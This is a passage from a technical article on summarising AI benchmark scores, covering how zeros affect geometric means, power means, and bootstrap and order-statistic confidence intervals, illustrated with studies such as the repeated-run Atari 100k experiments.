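Some researchers avoid zeros by adding 1 to every value, taking the geometric mean and then subtracting 1 from the result. de la Cruz and Kreft (2018), in *Geometric mean extension for data sets with zeros*, found this method in epidemiology, pharmacology, marine ecology and sociology. The table compares floors with added constants on the ten constructed scores.

| Value used | As a floor | As an added constant |
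|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.0 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The two methods give similar figures and are about equally sensitive to the chosen value. Chen and Roth's theorem applies to both. As the constant shrinks, the result depends increasingly on which scores are zero. *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) makes the same observation about regressions.

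Adding a constant preserves the differences between very low scores, whereas a floor of 1 treats 0, 0.4 and 0.8 as equal. But the constant alters every score, so with a constant of 1, doubling from 6 to 12 counts as a rise from 7 to 13. The human medians then no longer cancel exactly when two systems are compared, even if neither has a score near zero.

The effect of adding 1 also depends on the scale. The constant is 1% of the human level if that level is 100, but 100% of it if that level is 1.0. For the same ten results, the formula gives 15.8% of the human level on the first scale and 66% on the second. *Machine-learned patterns suggest that diversification drives economic development* (2018), a study of countries' exports, found that adding 1 introduced an artificial scale to data in which 1 meant "as much as expected".

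Crafter, a survival game for testing AI agents, uses an added constant on purpose. Agents can earn 22 achievements, and the score depends on the share of attempts in which they earn each one. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced the game, argues that earning a difficult achievement even rarely should count for more than earning an easy one more reliably. *ENGRAM* (2026), a later paper that tests agents on Crafter, gives the formula, where r is the success rate for an achievement:

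score = exp(average of log(1 + 100r)) − 1

Raising a score from 0% to 1% doubles the term inside the logarithm, from 1 to 2. Raising it from 50% to 100% nearly doubles the term, from 51 to 101, so the two improvements count almost equally. A floor of 1% would have given no credit for the first improvement.

*ENGRAM* also warns that averaging the scores of separate game worlds gives a different result from averaging the success rates across worlds and then computing the score. Suppose an agent earns 11 achievements in one world and the other 11 in a second. Across both worlds, each achievement has a success rate of 50%, so the score is 50. Within either world, half the rates are 100% and half are zero, so the score is 9. The same choice of whether to average the runs before or after taking logarithms arises in any benchmark with several runs per task.

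de la Cruz and Kreft propose two tests for any geometric mean that accepts zeros. It should match the ordinary geometric mean when there are no zeros, and it should never rise when scores fall or when someone adds a zero. Adding 1 fails the first test. A floor passes both if it lies below every positive score.

A formula by Habib fails the second test. It counts each zero as 1, takes the geometric mean, and multiplies it by the share of positive scores. The nine positive scores in the ten-task example have a geometric mean of 17.5% of the human level. If the human level is written as 1.0, including the zero raises Habib's figure to 18.8%, so the system's summary score rises when it fails another task.

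De la Cruz and Kreft instead recommend deriving the constant from the data. They use the largest constant that changes the geometric mean of the positive scores by less than a set tolerance, such as 0.001%. To compare several data sets, they calculate a constant for each and use the smallest. This would be awkward for a leaderboard, because a new entry could change the constant and therefore everyone else's score.

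### Reporting zeros separately

A designer can avoid choosing a value for failure by publishing both the share of tasks a system fails and the geometric mean of its scores on the rest. In the ten-task example, three scores are below 1% of the human level and the other seven have a geometric mean of 46.7. With a floor of 1, the geometric mean of all ten scores is 46.7^0.7 × 1^0.3 = 14.7. A reader who prefers another value for failure can replace the 1.

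The second figure is misleading when it appears alone. If "failure" means a score of exactly zero, the geometric mean of the nine other scores is 17.5. If the system improves from 0 to 0.5 on its failed task, that task is now included and the geometric mean falls to 12.3. Chen and Roth describe a similar flaw in replacing zeros with a positive value while leaving low positive scores unchanged. If a zero counts as 1 and a 0.4 counts as 0.4, improving from 0 to 0.4 on a task lowers a system's summary score.

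Two figures also don't produce a ranking when one system fails less often and the other scores higher on the tasks where it succeeds. Chen and Roth prove that no measure can avoid such choices in their setting. An effect measure that is defined at zero cannot have all three of the following properties: it is an average of individual effects, it does not depend on the unit, and it can be computed from the two groups' separate distributions.

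The last of these conditions matters less for benchmarks. Economists can't observe the same person with and without a training course, whereas two AI systems can attempt the same task. A designer can therefore compare two systems directly on the tasks where both score above zero. However, these comparisons can go round in a circle:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 20 | 40 |
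| System B | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| System C | 20 | 40 | 0 |

A and B both score above zero only on task 3, where A has twice B's score. The same method puts B ahead of C on task 1 and C ahead of A on task 2, so the rankings form a circle. Counting task wins gives the same circle, since each system beats the next on two of the three tasks. If a floor replaces the zeros, all three have the same geometric mean.

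### Compensation and power means

A floor limits how much one failure can cost, but gains elsewhere can still make up for it. In the geometric mean, a tenfold gain on one task exactly cancels a tenfold loss on another. Whether it should is a question about what the benchmark is for. The possible answers form a family called the power means:

Mₚ = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. It approaches the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati calls p the "compensability exponent" because it controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses.

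Suppose a system scores 100 on each of two tasks, and a new version scores 1,000 on one and 10 on the other.

| Exponent p | Summary | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 100 | 505 |
| 0.5 | Power mean | 100 | 302 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 100 | 100 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 100 | 19.8 |
| Minus infinity | Lowest score | 100 | 10 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of only 90 points on the first task offsets the second task's loss of 90 points. Under the harmonic mean, no score on the first task could offset that loss, because even an infinite one would leave the summary at 20.

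Power means with a positive exponent need no floor, because zero raised to a positive power is zero. They also give the same percentage of the human level whether that level is written as 1 or 100. With p = 0.1, the ten constructed scores give 8.4, close to the geometric mean with a floor of 0.01. The designer still has to choose the exponent, which determines how much a zero lowers the result. Among ten otherwise equal scores, one zero reduces the result by 65% with p = 0.1 and by 19% with p = 0.5.

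The geometric mean is appropriate when doubling a score is worth about the same on any task and from any starting score. Chen and Roth describe the equivalent in welfare economics, where a planner values a 1% rise in income equally for rich and poor. For a benchmark, this assumption is reasonable if the tasks test separate abilities, if no task depends on success in another, and if each additional point on a task matters less than the one before. A set of unrelated games roughly meets these conditions, at least for scores well above the minimum.

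It is a poor choice when a system needs all the abilities together. An agent that books travel has to find the flight, enter the right dates and pay, and being ten times better at searching doesn't help if it enters the wrong dates. Fourati makes this argument about general intelligence, saying that reasoning depends on memory and that a complete failure in one faculty limits the others. The harmonic mean or the lowest score suits such systems better, though Fourati rejects the lowest score as a practical measure because it changes only when the weakest area improves.

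Fourati averages the power means over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7. This avoids choosing a single exponent, but zeros are still a problem. When GPT-5's one zero is replaced by a floor of a millionth, the power mean is close to zero for most of the negative exponents, so they add almost nothing to the average. Fourati also notes that 24 is closer than 58 to the 10–18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support, because percentages from two different tests need not agree.

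A designer can keep the geometric mean but limit how much high scores offset low ones by capping every score at the human level. The new version in the table would then score 100 and 10, with a geometric mean of 32 instead of 100. Performance above the human level would no longer raise the mean, but a full score on one task would still partly offset a low score on another.

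## Sampling theory and the bootstrap

The system in the ten-task example has a geometric mean of 14.7 and a median of 15. Ten other tasks of the same kind would have given different figures, and so would a second attempt at the same ten. We need to know how large such differences usually are to judge whether a lead on a leaderboard is meaningful.

### Tasks, runs and players

Chance affects a human-normalised summary through the designers' choice of tasks, the variation between each system's runs, and the particular people who set the human medians. Which of these matters depends on the claim the summary is meant to support.

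| Claim | Sources of chance |
|---|---|
| System A would beat system B again on these tasks | Runs |
| A would beat B on other tasks of this kind | Tasks, runs |
| A is at the human level on these tasks | Runs, players |
| A is at the human level on tasks of this kind | Tasks, runs, players |

The first two rows leave out the players because human medians cancel in a comparison of geometric means, as long as no score reaches the floor or the cap. A comparison of medians needs the players in every row, because the human medians do not cancel there.

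Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The variance of a system's average score then has two parts. For n tasks with K runs each:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n

This works for the geometric mean if we take the logarithm of each run's score before averaging. Suppose the log scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 between tasks (close to the 2.49 in the ten-task example) and 0.5 between runs of the same task. With a hundred tasks and one run each, the standard error is √6.5 / 10, or 0.255. A 95% interval extends from the geometric mean divided by 1.65 to the geometric mean multiplied by 1.65. If the claim is only about these hundred tasks, the standard error is 0.05 and the factor is 1.10.

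Unlimited extra runs would only reduce the factor from 1.65 to 1.63. Repeating runs is therefore worthwhile for claims about a fixed set of tasks, but claims about this kind of task in general need more tasks. Extra runs help more on tests with right-or-wrong answers. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a second run of each question cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited runs cut it by two thirds.

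If ten people play each of a hundred games, the players add an error of about 4%, as calculated earlier for log scores with a standard deviation of 1. For a claim about the human level on these hundred tasks, this is almost as large as the 5% error from the runs, and the two combine to 6.4%. For a claim about tasks in general, the players' error barely changes the total.

In practice, nobody draws games at random from a pool. An interval over tasks accounts for the variation that random selection would cause, but not for a designer's tendency to pick games that current systems find hard.

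### Resampling the tasks

The bootstrap uses the observed tasks as a stand-in for the pool. For a summary over tasks it works like this:

1. Work out one normalised score per task, after combining the system's runs.
2. Draw n tasks at random with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Compute the summary of the drawn scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually between 500 and 10,000.
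5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval, known as the percentile interval.

The table shows two possible draws from the ten constructed scores, with a floor of 1 for the geometric mean.

| Drawn scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.4, 0.4, 6, 12, 12, 25, 40, 40, 150 | 28.6 | 9.4 | 12 |
| 0.8, 6, 6, 12, 18, 25, 40, 150, 2,500, 2,500 | 526 | 38.6 | 21.5 |

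About 35% of bootstrap draws leave out the task that scored 2,500. The arithmetic mean averages 28 across those draws and is at least 250 in every other draw.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) use the bootstrap for medians. For 304 prompts in three categories, they count how many more characters a chatbot's answer has than a minimal sufficient answer. In each of 1,000 bootstrap rounds, they resample the prompts within each category and average the three category medians. The resulting intervals support claims about other prompts of the same three types.

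Borisov and colleagues print each interval as the score plus or minus half the interval's width, and they note that this hides any asymmetry. On ratio scores, the asymmetry can be extreme. The percentile interval for the median of the ten constructed scores is 0.8 to 87.5. In their notation this would be 15 ± 43, which would suggest that the median might be as low as −28. It is safer to print both ends of the interval, or the factor by which the summary could be too high or too low.

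### Resampling runs, families and players

For a claim about a fixed set of tasks, the bootstrap keeps every task and resamples only the runs. If a system has K runs on a task, each round draws K of them with replacement, recomputes the task's score, and then recomputes the summary. The method needs several runs per task, because with only one, every round gives the same summary and the interval has no width. With three runs, the estimated standard error of the geometric mean is about 18% too small, because the variance among K observed runs is on average only (K − 1)/K of the true variance.

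Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, take the fixed-task approach. They rate 39 language models from head-to-head play in ten games, including chess and poker. They bootstrap 500 times, resampling the matches between each pair of models in each game but always keeping the same ten games. The 95% intervals average about 14 rating points in width, and the best and worst models are 346 points apart.

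These intervals do not account for the choice of games. Plomecka and colleagues checked its effect separately by dropping one game at a time. Their rank correlations imply that between 10 and 26 of the 741 pairs of models change order, depending on the game dropped. The four highest-rated models stay in the top four each time.

The same paper also shows that counting one event several times makes results look more precise than they are. In two of its games, two copies of one model play against two copies of another. Counting each of these matches as four results, one for each pair of opponents, shrinks the average interval from 13.8 to 12.7 points without adding any matches.

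Related tasks cause a similar problem. Five levels of the same game provide less information than five different games, because a system that fails one level will probably fail the others. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages.

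A hierarchical bootstrap deals with this by resampling groups before their members. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give an example from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They ran models about eight times on each of 170 tasks, which belong to families of related tasks. Each model's summary is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Their bootstrap has three levels:

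1. Draw task families with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw runs with replacement.

Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and recomputed the trend in time horizons each time. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Resampling runs within each resampled task counts some of the noise twice, because each task's average already includes the random variation between its runs. In Miller's right-or-wrong example with eight runs per question, the standard error would be about 8% too large. With the log scores above, the excess would be well under 1%. A designer who wants only the total uncertainty can resample only the tasks and keep each task's runs together.

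Kwa and colleagues also separate the sources of uncertainty in a forecast based on their trend, by resampling only the tasks in one analysis, only the runs in another, and only the models in a third. They represent human variation by multiplying each task's duration by a random factor taken from the spread of people's completion times. A game benchmark can similarly resample its players. It should keep each player's scores together, because someone who is good at one game is often good at others. In AI GameStore, this would mean drawing 106 people who each played ten games, rather than about a thousand separate scores.

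### How many tasks each summary needs

The geometric mean has a simple standard error because its logarithm is an ordinary average. If s is the standard deviation of the log scores, then

standard error of the log geometric mean = s / √n

For the median m of a large number of tasks,

standard error of the median = 1 / (2 f(m) √n)

where f(m) is the density of scores at the median, meaning the share of tasks per unit of score there. The statisticians Cheung and Lee give the general formula for any percentile, of which this is the middle case. To see where it comes from, count the tasks that score below the true median. The count is n/2 on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Near the median there are about n f(m) tasks per unit of score, so an excess of √n/2 tasks shifts the sample median by √n/2 divided by n f(m), which is 1 / (2 f(m) √n).

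If the log scores on n tasks follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the geometric mean and the median estimate the same quantity. The density at the centre is 1 / (s√(2π)), so on the log scale the median's standard error is √(π/2) × s/√n, or 1.25 times that of the geometric mean. Precision grows with the square root of the number of tasks, so matching the geometric mean's precision with the median takes π/2 times as many tasks, or 57% more. The next table gives the figures for other symmetric distributions of log scores.

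| Distribution of log scores | Tasks the median needs to match 100 tasks for the geometric mean |
|---|---|
| Uniform (flat, with no tails) | 300 |
| Normal | 157 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom (slightly heavy tails) | 104 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 62 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavy tails) | 50 |

When log scores have heavy tails, a few extreme values add a lot to s but do not affect the density in the middle, so the median is more precise than the geometric mean. A floor and a cap limit how heavy the tails can be. With limits of 1 and 10,000, no two log scores can differ by more than 9.2. Lowering the floor moves zeros further from the other scores. In the ten-task example, lowering it from 1 to 0.01 raises s from 2.5 to 3.4, so the geometric mean would need almost twice as many tasks for the same precision, while the median's precision would not change.

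The arithmetic mean is much less precise on data like these. If log scores are normal with a standard deviation of 2.5 and there is no cap, its standard error with a hundred tasks is 227% of its value, compared with about 25% for the geometric mean.

The median is least reliable when the scores fall into two clusters of about equal size, as in the earlier example of a system that scores either 1 or 80. The density at the median is then close to zero, so the formula gives a very large standard error. If both scores are equally common in the pool, the median of 101 tasks is equally likely to be 1 or 80, depending on which type of task the designers happened to draw more often. The geometric mean is usually between 5.8 and 13.7. With 1,001 tasks, its range narrows to between 7.8 and 10.2, but the median is still equally likely to be 1 or 80.

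This happens only when the two groups are nearly equal in size. If 60% of the pool gave a score of 80, the median score of 101 sampled tasks would be 80 about 98% of the time.

### Bootstrapping a median

With an odd number of tasks, the median of every resample is one of the original scores. With eleven tasks, the resample's median equals the observed median 24% of the time and is one of the middle three scores 65% of the time. Because these probabilities depend only on the number of tasks, we can calculate the bootstrap distribution without simulation. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) gives the formula. For odd n, the chance that a resample's median is no higher than the jth lowest score equals the chance that more than half of n draws land on the j lowest-scoring tasks. With an even number of tasks, the median can also fall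 halfway between two scores, so ten tasks can give up to 55 different medians.

The bootstrap distribution of a median consists of a few spikes, whose positions depend on the gaps between neighbouring scores. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) points out that this distribution is very sensitive to the gaps near the centre of the sample. Two benchmarks drawn from the same pool can have quite different gaps there, so the bootstrap can give their medians very different standard errors.

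The bootstrap's variance estimate for the median approaches the right value as the number of tasks, n, grows, but only slowly. *QANOVA* (2019) notes this convergence and gives references to the proofs. Martin and Hall (1988) showed in *Exact convergence rate of bootstrap quantile variance estimator* that the relative error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4). For an average, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many tasks for the median and four times as many for the geometric mean.

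Only a few tasks determine the bootstrap result for the median. Across resamples, the median moves about √n/2 places up or down the sorted list, which is five places with a hundred tasks. The bootstrap in effect estimates the density at the median from roughly √n scores, so the estimate has a relative error of about 1/√(√n), or n^(−1/4).

Statisticians have tried to improve on this by smoothing, which adds a little random noise to each drawn score, or by drawing fewer than n scores at a time. Smoothing can bring the rate close to n^(−1/2), according to *Iterated smoothed bootstrap confidence intervals for population quantiles*, but the analyst has to choose how much noise to add. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* reports that smoothing gave somewhat better but still not great results for medians of 15 values.

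The sources seem to disagree about bootstrap intervals. *Iterated smoothed bootstrap confidence intervals for population quantiles* describes the coverage of conventional bootstrap intervals for quantiles as notably poor, while *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* considers the percentile interval for the median "not bad". This is partly because there are several kinds of bootstrap interval. One kind is the median plus or minus a multiple of its bootstrap standard error, and so inherits the slow convergence of that standard error. Hall and Martin (1991), in *On the error incurred using the bootstrap variance estimate*, proved that the coverage error of such two-sided intervals shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1) in more familiar problems. The percentile interval takes its endpoints from scores near the middle of the sorted list, as the exact method does, and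 does not use the standard error.

The order-statistic interval for the median uses the fact that each task drawn from the pool has an even chance of scoring below the pool's true median. The number of tasks below it therefore follows the same distribution as the number of heads in n coin tosses, where n is the number of tasks drawn. With a hundred tasks, the interval from the 40th to the 61st score contains the true median whenever between 40 and 60 tasks fall below it, which has a probability of 96.5% whatever the shape of the distribution. The next narrower symmetric interval, from the 41st to the 60th score, has a probability of 94.3%. The percentile bootstrap gives nearly the same interval, with endpoints about ten places either side of the middle of the ranked scores.

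The order-statistic interval takes one line of code and is a good check on the bootstrap interval for the median. If the two differ much, either the number of tasks is small or the code has a bug. The coin-toss argument assumes that tasks are independent, so it does not work for families of related tasks.

### Intervals from ten tasks

With ten tasks, the interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest score misses the true median only if nine or more scores fall on the same side of it. Each score is equally likely to fall on either side, so this happens with probability 22/1,024, and the interval's coverage is 97.9%. The next narrower interval, from the third-lowest to the third-highest score, has a coverage of only 89.1%.

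The usual small-sample method for the geometric mean is to calculate a t interval on the log scores, which is their average plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, and then exponentiate the ends. The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because s, the standard deviation of the log scores, is itself estimated from ten values. Here the average is 2.691 and the standard error is 2.486 / √10, or 0.786, so the interval runs from exp(0.91) to exp(4.47), or about 2.5 to 87.

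The last column of the next table shows each interval's log width, the natural logarithm of the upper end divided by the lower end.

| Summary and method | Interval | Log width |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, t interval | 2.5 to 87 | 3.6 |
| Median, percentile bootstrap | 0.8 to 87.5 | 4.7 |
| Median, order statistics | 0.4 to 150 | 5.9 |

The system's performance could be anywhere from a small fraction of the human level to close to it, or above it according to the last row. The order-statistic interval is wider partly because it has higher coverage, since no symmetric version has exactly 95%.

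None of these intervals is reliable with so few tasks. The t interval assumes roughly normal log scores, but three of the ten are at the floor and one is far above the rest. If the top score were 250 instead of 2,500, the interval would be 2.8 to 50. With a floor of 0.01, it would be 0.7 to 96. Even if the log scores were normal, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the value estimated from ten scores.

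The order-statistic interval does not make this assumption, but each endpoint is a single score. If the second-highest score were 1,500 instead of 150, the upper endpoint would be 1,500 and the median would still be 15.

More tasks narrow the intervals considerably. If each of the ten scores occurred ten times on a benchmark of a hundred independent tasks, the interval would be 9.2 to 23.6 for the geometric mean and 6 to 25 for the median.

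Recent advice on small evaluations is divided. Miller recommends the s/√n formula for averages and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the summary or the sampling is complicated. The geometric mean is a plain average on the log scale, so the formula is enough for it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against that formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula when n is large.

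Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 right-or-wrong questions and counted how often each method's interval contained the true success rate. The standard formula and the bootstrap both produced intervals that were too narrow. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller tests. A system that answers every question wrong also gets an interval of zero width, as if its success rate were known exactly.

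The recommended alternatives, Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval for proportions, do not carry over directly to human-normalised scores, because the recommended versions assume that each result is a success or a failure, or belongs to one of a few categories. The warning about the bootstrap still applies. With ten tasks, a percentile interval for the geometric mean is about 18% narrower on the log scale than the t interval, because the bootstrap uses a slightly smaller standard deviation and makes no allowance for the uncertainty in estimating it. If all ten of a system's scores were at the floor, both methods would give an interval of zero width.

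### Comparing two systems

Many leaderboard readers compare two systems by checking whether their intervals overlap, which is too strict a test even when the systems were tested on separate sets of tasks. If two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the scores differ by 2 × 1.96 standard errors of a single score, but a difference of √2 × 1.96 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level.

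Comparing two systems by their separate intervals is even less reliable when both attempt the same tasks. A sample with more easy tasks raises both scores, so variation in the sample widens each interval but has much less effect on the difference between the scores. Kwa and colleagues make this point about time horizons. Their errors for individual models are large but highly correlated, so they are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

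For the geometric mean, the comparison needs only the difference between the two systems' log scores on each task:

dᵢ = log(A's score on task i) − log(B's score on task i)

The exponential of the average dᵢ is A's geometric mean divided by B's. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where

variance of the differences = s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B

and r is the correlation between the two systems' log scores across tasks.

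Suppose models A and B attempt the same hundred tasks and have geometric means of 22.5 and 15, and both have log scores with a standard deviation of 2.5. Their separate 95% intervals, 13.8 to 36.7 and 9.2 to 24.5, overlap. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete. If the log scores had the same correlation, their differences would have a standard deviation of 1.84. The ratio of A's geometric mean to B's is 1.5, and its 95% interval would be 1.05 to 2.15, which excludes 1. An analysis that ignored the pairing of scores by task would give an interval of 0.75 to 3.0.

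When both systems' scores have the same spread, pairing them reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to their correlation. Miller calls this a free gain in precision and recommends publishing paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations. In his worked example, he uses a correlation of 0.5 and claims a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.

The paired bootstrap is the version for any summary:

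1. Draw n tasks with replacement.
2. Take both systems' scores on every drawn task.
3. Compute each system's summary and divide one by the other.
4. Repeat many times and check whether the interval for the ratio excludes 1.

If the tasks come in families, whole families should be drawn in the first step.

Runs can be paired as well. Plomecka and colleagues play many of their matches twice from the same random starting conditions, with the models' positions swapped. Resampling each pair of matches together narrows the intervals by 10% in poker and 12% in a bargaining game.

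The ratio of two systems' median scores can differ from the median of their per-task ratios. Suppose A scores 1, 10 and 100 on three tasks and B scores 2, 20 and 5. A's median is 10 and B's is 5, so A leads by a factor of two. The per-task ratios of A to B are 0.5, 0.5 and 20, and their median is 0.5, which puts B ahead. A benchmark that ranks systems by their medians therefore has to bootstrap the ratio of the medians. With geometric means, the two calculations always agree, and in this example both give 1.71.

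Pairing also helps the median less than the geometric mean. If two systems' log scores are jointly normal with a correlation of r, their sample medians have a correlation of (2/π) × arcsin(r). At r = 0.73 this is 0.52, so pairing reduces the variance of the gap between medians by 52%, compared with 73% for the geometric mean. Detecting the same lead with the median therefore takes 2.8 times as many tasks as with the geometric mean, while estimating a single system's score equally precisely takes 1.57 times as many. Heavier tails would reduce this disadvantage.

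Small samples are still a problem with paired data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the standard paired formula and the paired bootstrap both gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets of right-or-wrong questions. With the spread and correlation assumed above, A's geometric mean would have to be about 3.7 times B's on ten tasks, or 1.4 times on a hundred, before a paired t interval for the ratio excluded 1.

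## Repeated runs on Atari games

Sampling theory can predict how much a summary will vary, but only for an assumed distribution of scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured the variation directly by training five game-playing programs a hundred times each on 26 Atari games. They then checked what researchers would have concluded from a handful of those runs.

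### A hundred runs per game

The experiment used Atari 100k, a benchmark of how quickly programs learn. A program gets 100,000 steps of practice per game, or two to three hours of play. One run means training a program from scratch on one game, then averaging its score over 100 episodes. The five programs (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) all build on an earlier Atari agent called Rainbow. The papers that reported these programs' results used 5 to 20 runs per game, and many other papers on the benchmark used 3.

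To compute the usual Atari median, researchers average the runs for each game, then take the median of the 26 averages. Agarwal and colleagues drew a small set of runs from their hundred and computed this median, repeating the process 100,000 times. They set the human level at 1.0, so a difference of 0.03 is 3% of the gap between random and human play.

Many published medians turned out far too high or too low. DER had a lower published median than OTR but is probably the better program. With five runs per game, the 95% interval for SPR's lead over DrQ was −0.09 to 0.18, so it was unclear which was ahead.

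The median is also biased, meaning that its average over many small experiments differs from the value that unlimited runs would give. For SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, while SPR's average gain over a version of DrQ with standard settings was only 0.08. The size and direction of the bias depend on the program, so the bias doesn't cancel when two programs are compared.

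A small example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose a program always scores 0.2 on one game and 1.0 on another, and on a third it scores 0 in half its runs and 0.6 in the rest. The third game's true average is 0.3, which is also the true median across the three games. With one run per game, the median is 0.2 half the time and 0.6 the other half, so it averages 0.4. If each game's score is the mean of two runs, the median averages 0.35. The bias arises because noise changes which game is in the middle, and the scores of the neighbouring games are not equally far from the true median.

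To find out how many runs it takes to show an improvement, Agarwal and colleagues compared two sets of SPR runs after raising the scores in one set by a known percentage. With the median, detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. When they left both sets unchanged, medians from 100 runs could still differ by 20% by chance, so 100 runs may be too few to establish a 10% improvement. The study took 18,200 runs and at least 2,400 days of processor time, so few research groups could repeat it for each new program.

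Neither more runs nor a different summary statistic can correct for scores that researchers collected under different rules. CURL reported the best of ten evaluations made during training, while other papers reported the final result. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the best-of-ten rule to DER, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

### The interquartile mean and its companions

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead of the median. They pool the scores from every run of every game, drop the lowest 25% and the highest 25%, and average the rest. With 26 games and 10 runs each, the IQM is the mean of the middle 130 of 260 scores.

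They prefer the IQM to the median mainly because it is more stable. For SPR, the expected IQM with 3 runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.006, while the expected median differed by 0.05. The IQM's intervals were also much narrower, and it detected the same improvement with far fewer runs. It also uses half of all the scores, while the median uses only the middle one or two game averages.

They suggest the optimality gap for readers who care mainly about reaching a target, such as the human level:

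optimality gap = average over all runs of max(1 − score, 0)

A run at half the human level adds 0.5 to the sum and a run at or above the human level adds nothing, so a lower sum is better. Like a cap at the human level, this measure keeps any single game from dominating the result.

A performance profile is a curve that plots, for each threshold, the share of runs that score above that threshold. The median of the pooled runs is the threshold at which the curve crosses one half, and the optimality gap is the area above the curve between thresholds of 0 and 1. Two programs' curves usually cross, so which program is ahead depends on the threshold. In the longer Atari test, which allows 200 million frames of training per game, an agent called IQN looks better than Rainbow at thresholds above twice the human level and worse below that.

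In that longer test, Agarwal and colleagues compared eight agents on 55 games, and the median, the IQM and the optimality gap each ranked them differently. The optimality gap ranking suggests that recent agents had improved on average while doing worse on the games where they were still below human level. The mean was again sensitive to extreme scores. Two agents scored more than 50 times the human level in James Bond, and a score of 50 in one of 55 games adds 0.9 to the mean.

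### How often the intervals are right

Agarwal and colleagues also checked how often 95% bootstrap intervals contain the true value when the games stay fixed and only the runs are resampled. They ran DER another hundred times, treated the result from all 200 runs as the truth, and drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs. Of the four kinds of bootstrap interval they tried, the percentile interval worked best. With 10 runs per game it was accurate for both the median and the IQM. With 3 runs it was too narrow, so it contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

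The paper plots the coverage instead of listing percentages, so the figures here are rough estimates, based on the earlier point that K runs show on average only (K − 1)/K of the true variance. For a summary that behaves like an ordinary average over many games, a nominal 95% interval should contain the true value about 89% of the time with 3 runs, 92% with 5 and 94% with 10.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Position*. They compared eight algorithms on 14 classic learning problems, using about 334,000 runs of each algorithm on each problem to establish the ground truth. In the text, they write that bootstrap intervals need at least 100 runs per problem, but their graph's caption gives 10, 50 or 100, depending on how the summary weights the problems.

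Agarwal and colleagues tested whether one program's interval contains its true score, while Jordan and colleagues required all eight intervals to be right at once. So the second group divided the permitted error by the 112 combinations of algorithm and problem, which leaves about 0.04% for each. Intervals that strict depend on the extreme ends of the bootstrap distribution, which a few runs can't estimate well. Ten runs may therefore be enough to report one system's score on a fixed set of games, but too few to rank a whole leaderboard with confidence.

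Single games need more runs than a summary across games does. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals for one game's average needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were not enough. In one example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), accurate bootstrap intervals took about 20 runs. With only a few runs, an interval can be misleadingly narrow. On two of the simulated robot tasks in *CRAX* (2026), the interval from 3 runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first runs happened to agree.

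### Resampling the games as well

All of these intervals are for repeated runs on the same games. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs for the 200-million-frame results, and the intervals became much wider. They attribute this to the large differences in performance between games.

Such intervals can be wide. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports that DIAMOND, a later agent that learns from a simulation of the game, has a mean of 1.46 over the 26 games of Atari 100k, with a standard deviation of 2.08 between games. A 95% t interval over games is therefore roughly 0.6 to 2.3. DIAMOND's mean is above the human level on these 26 games, but the data don't show that it would be above that level on other games.

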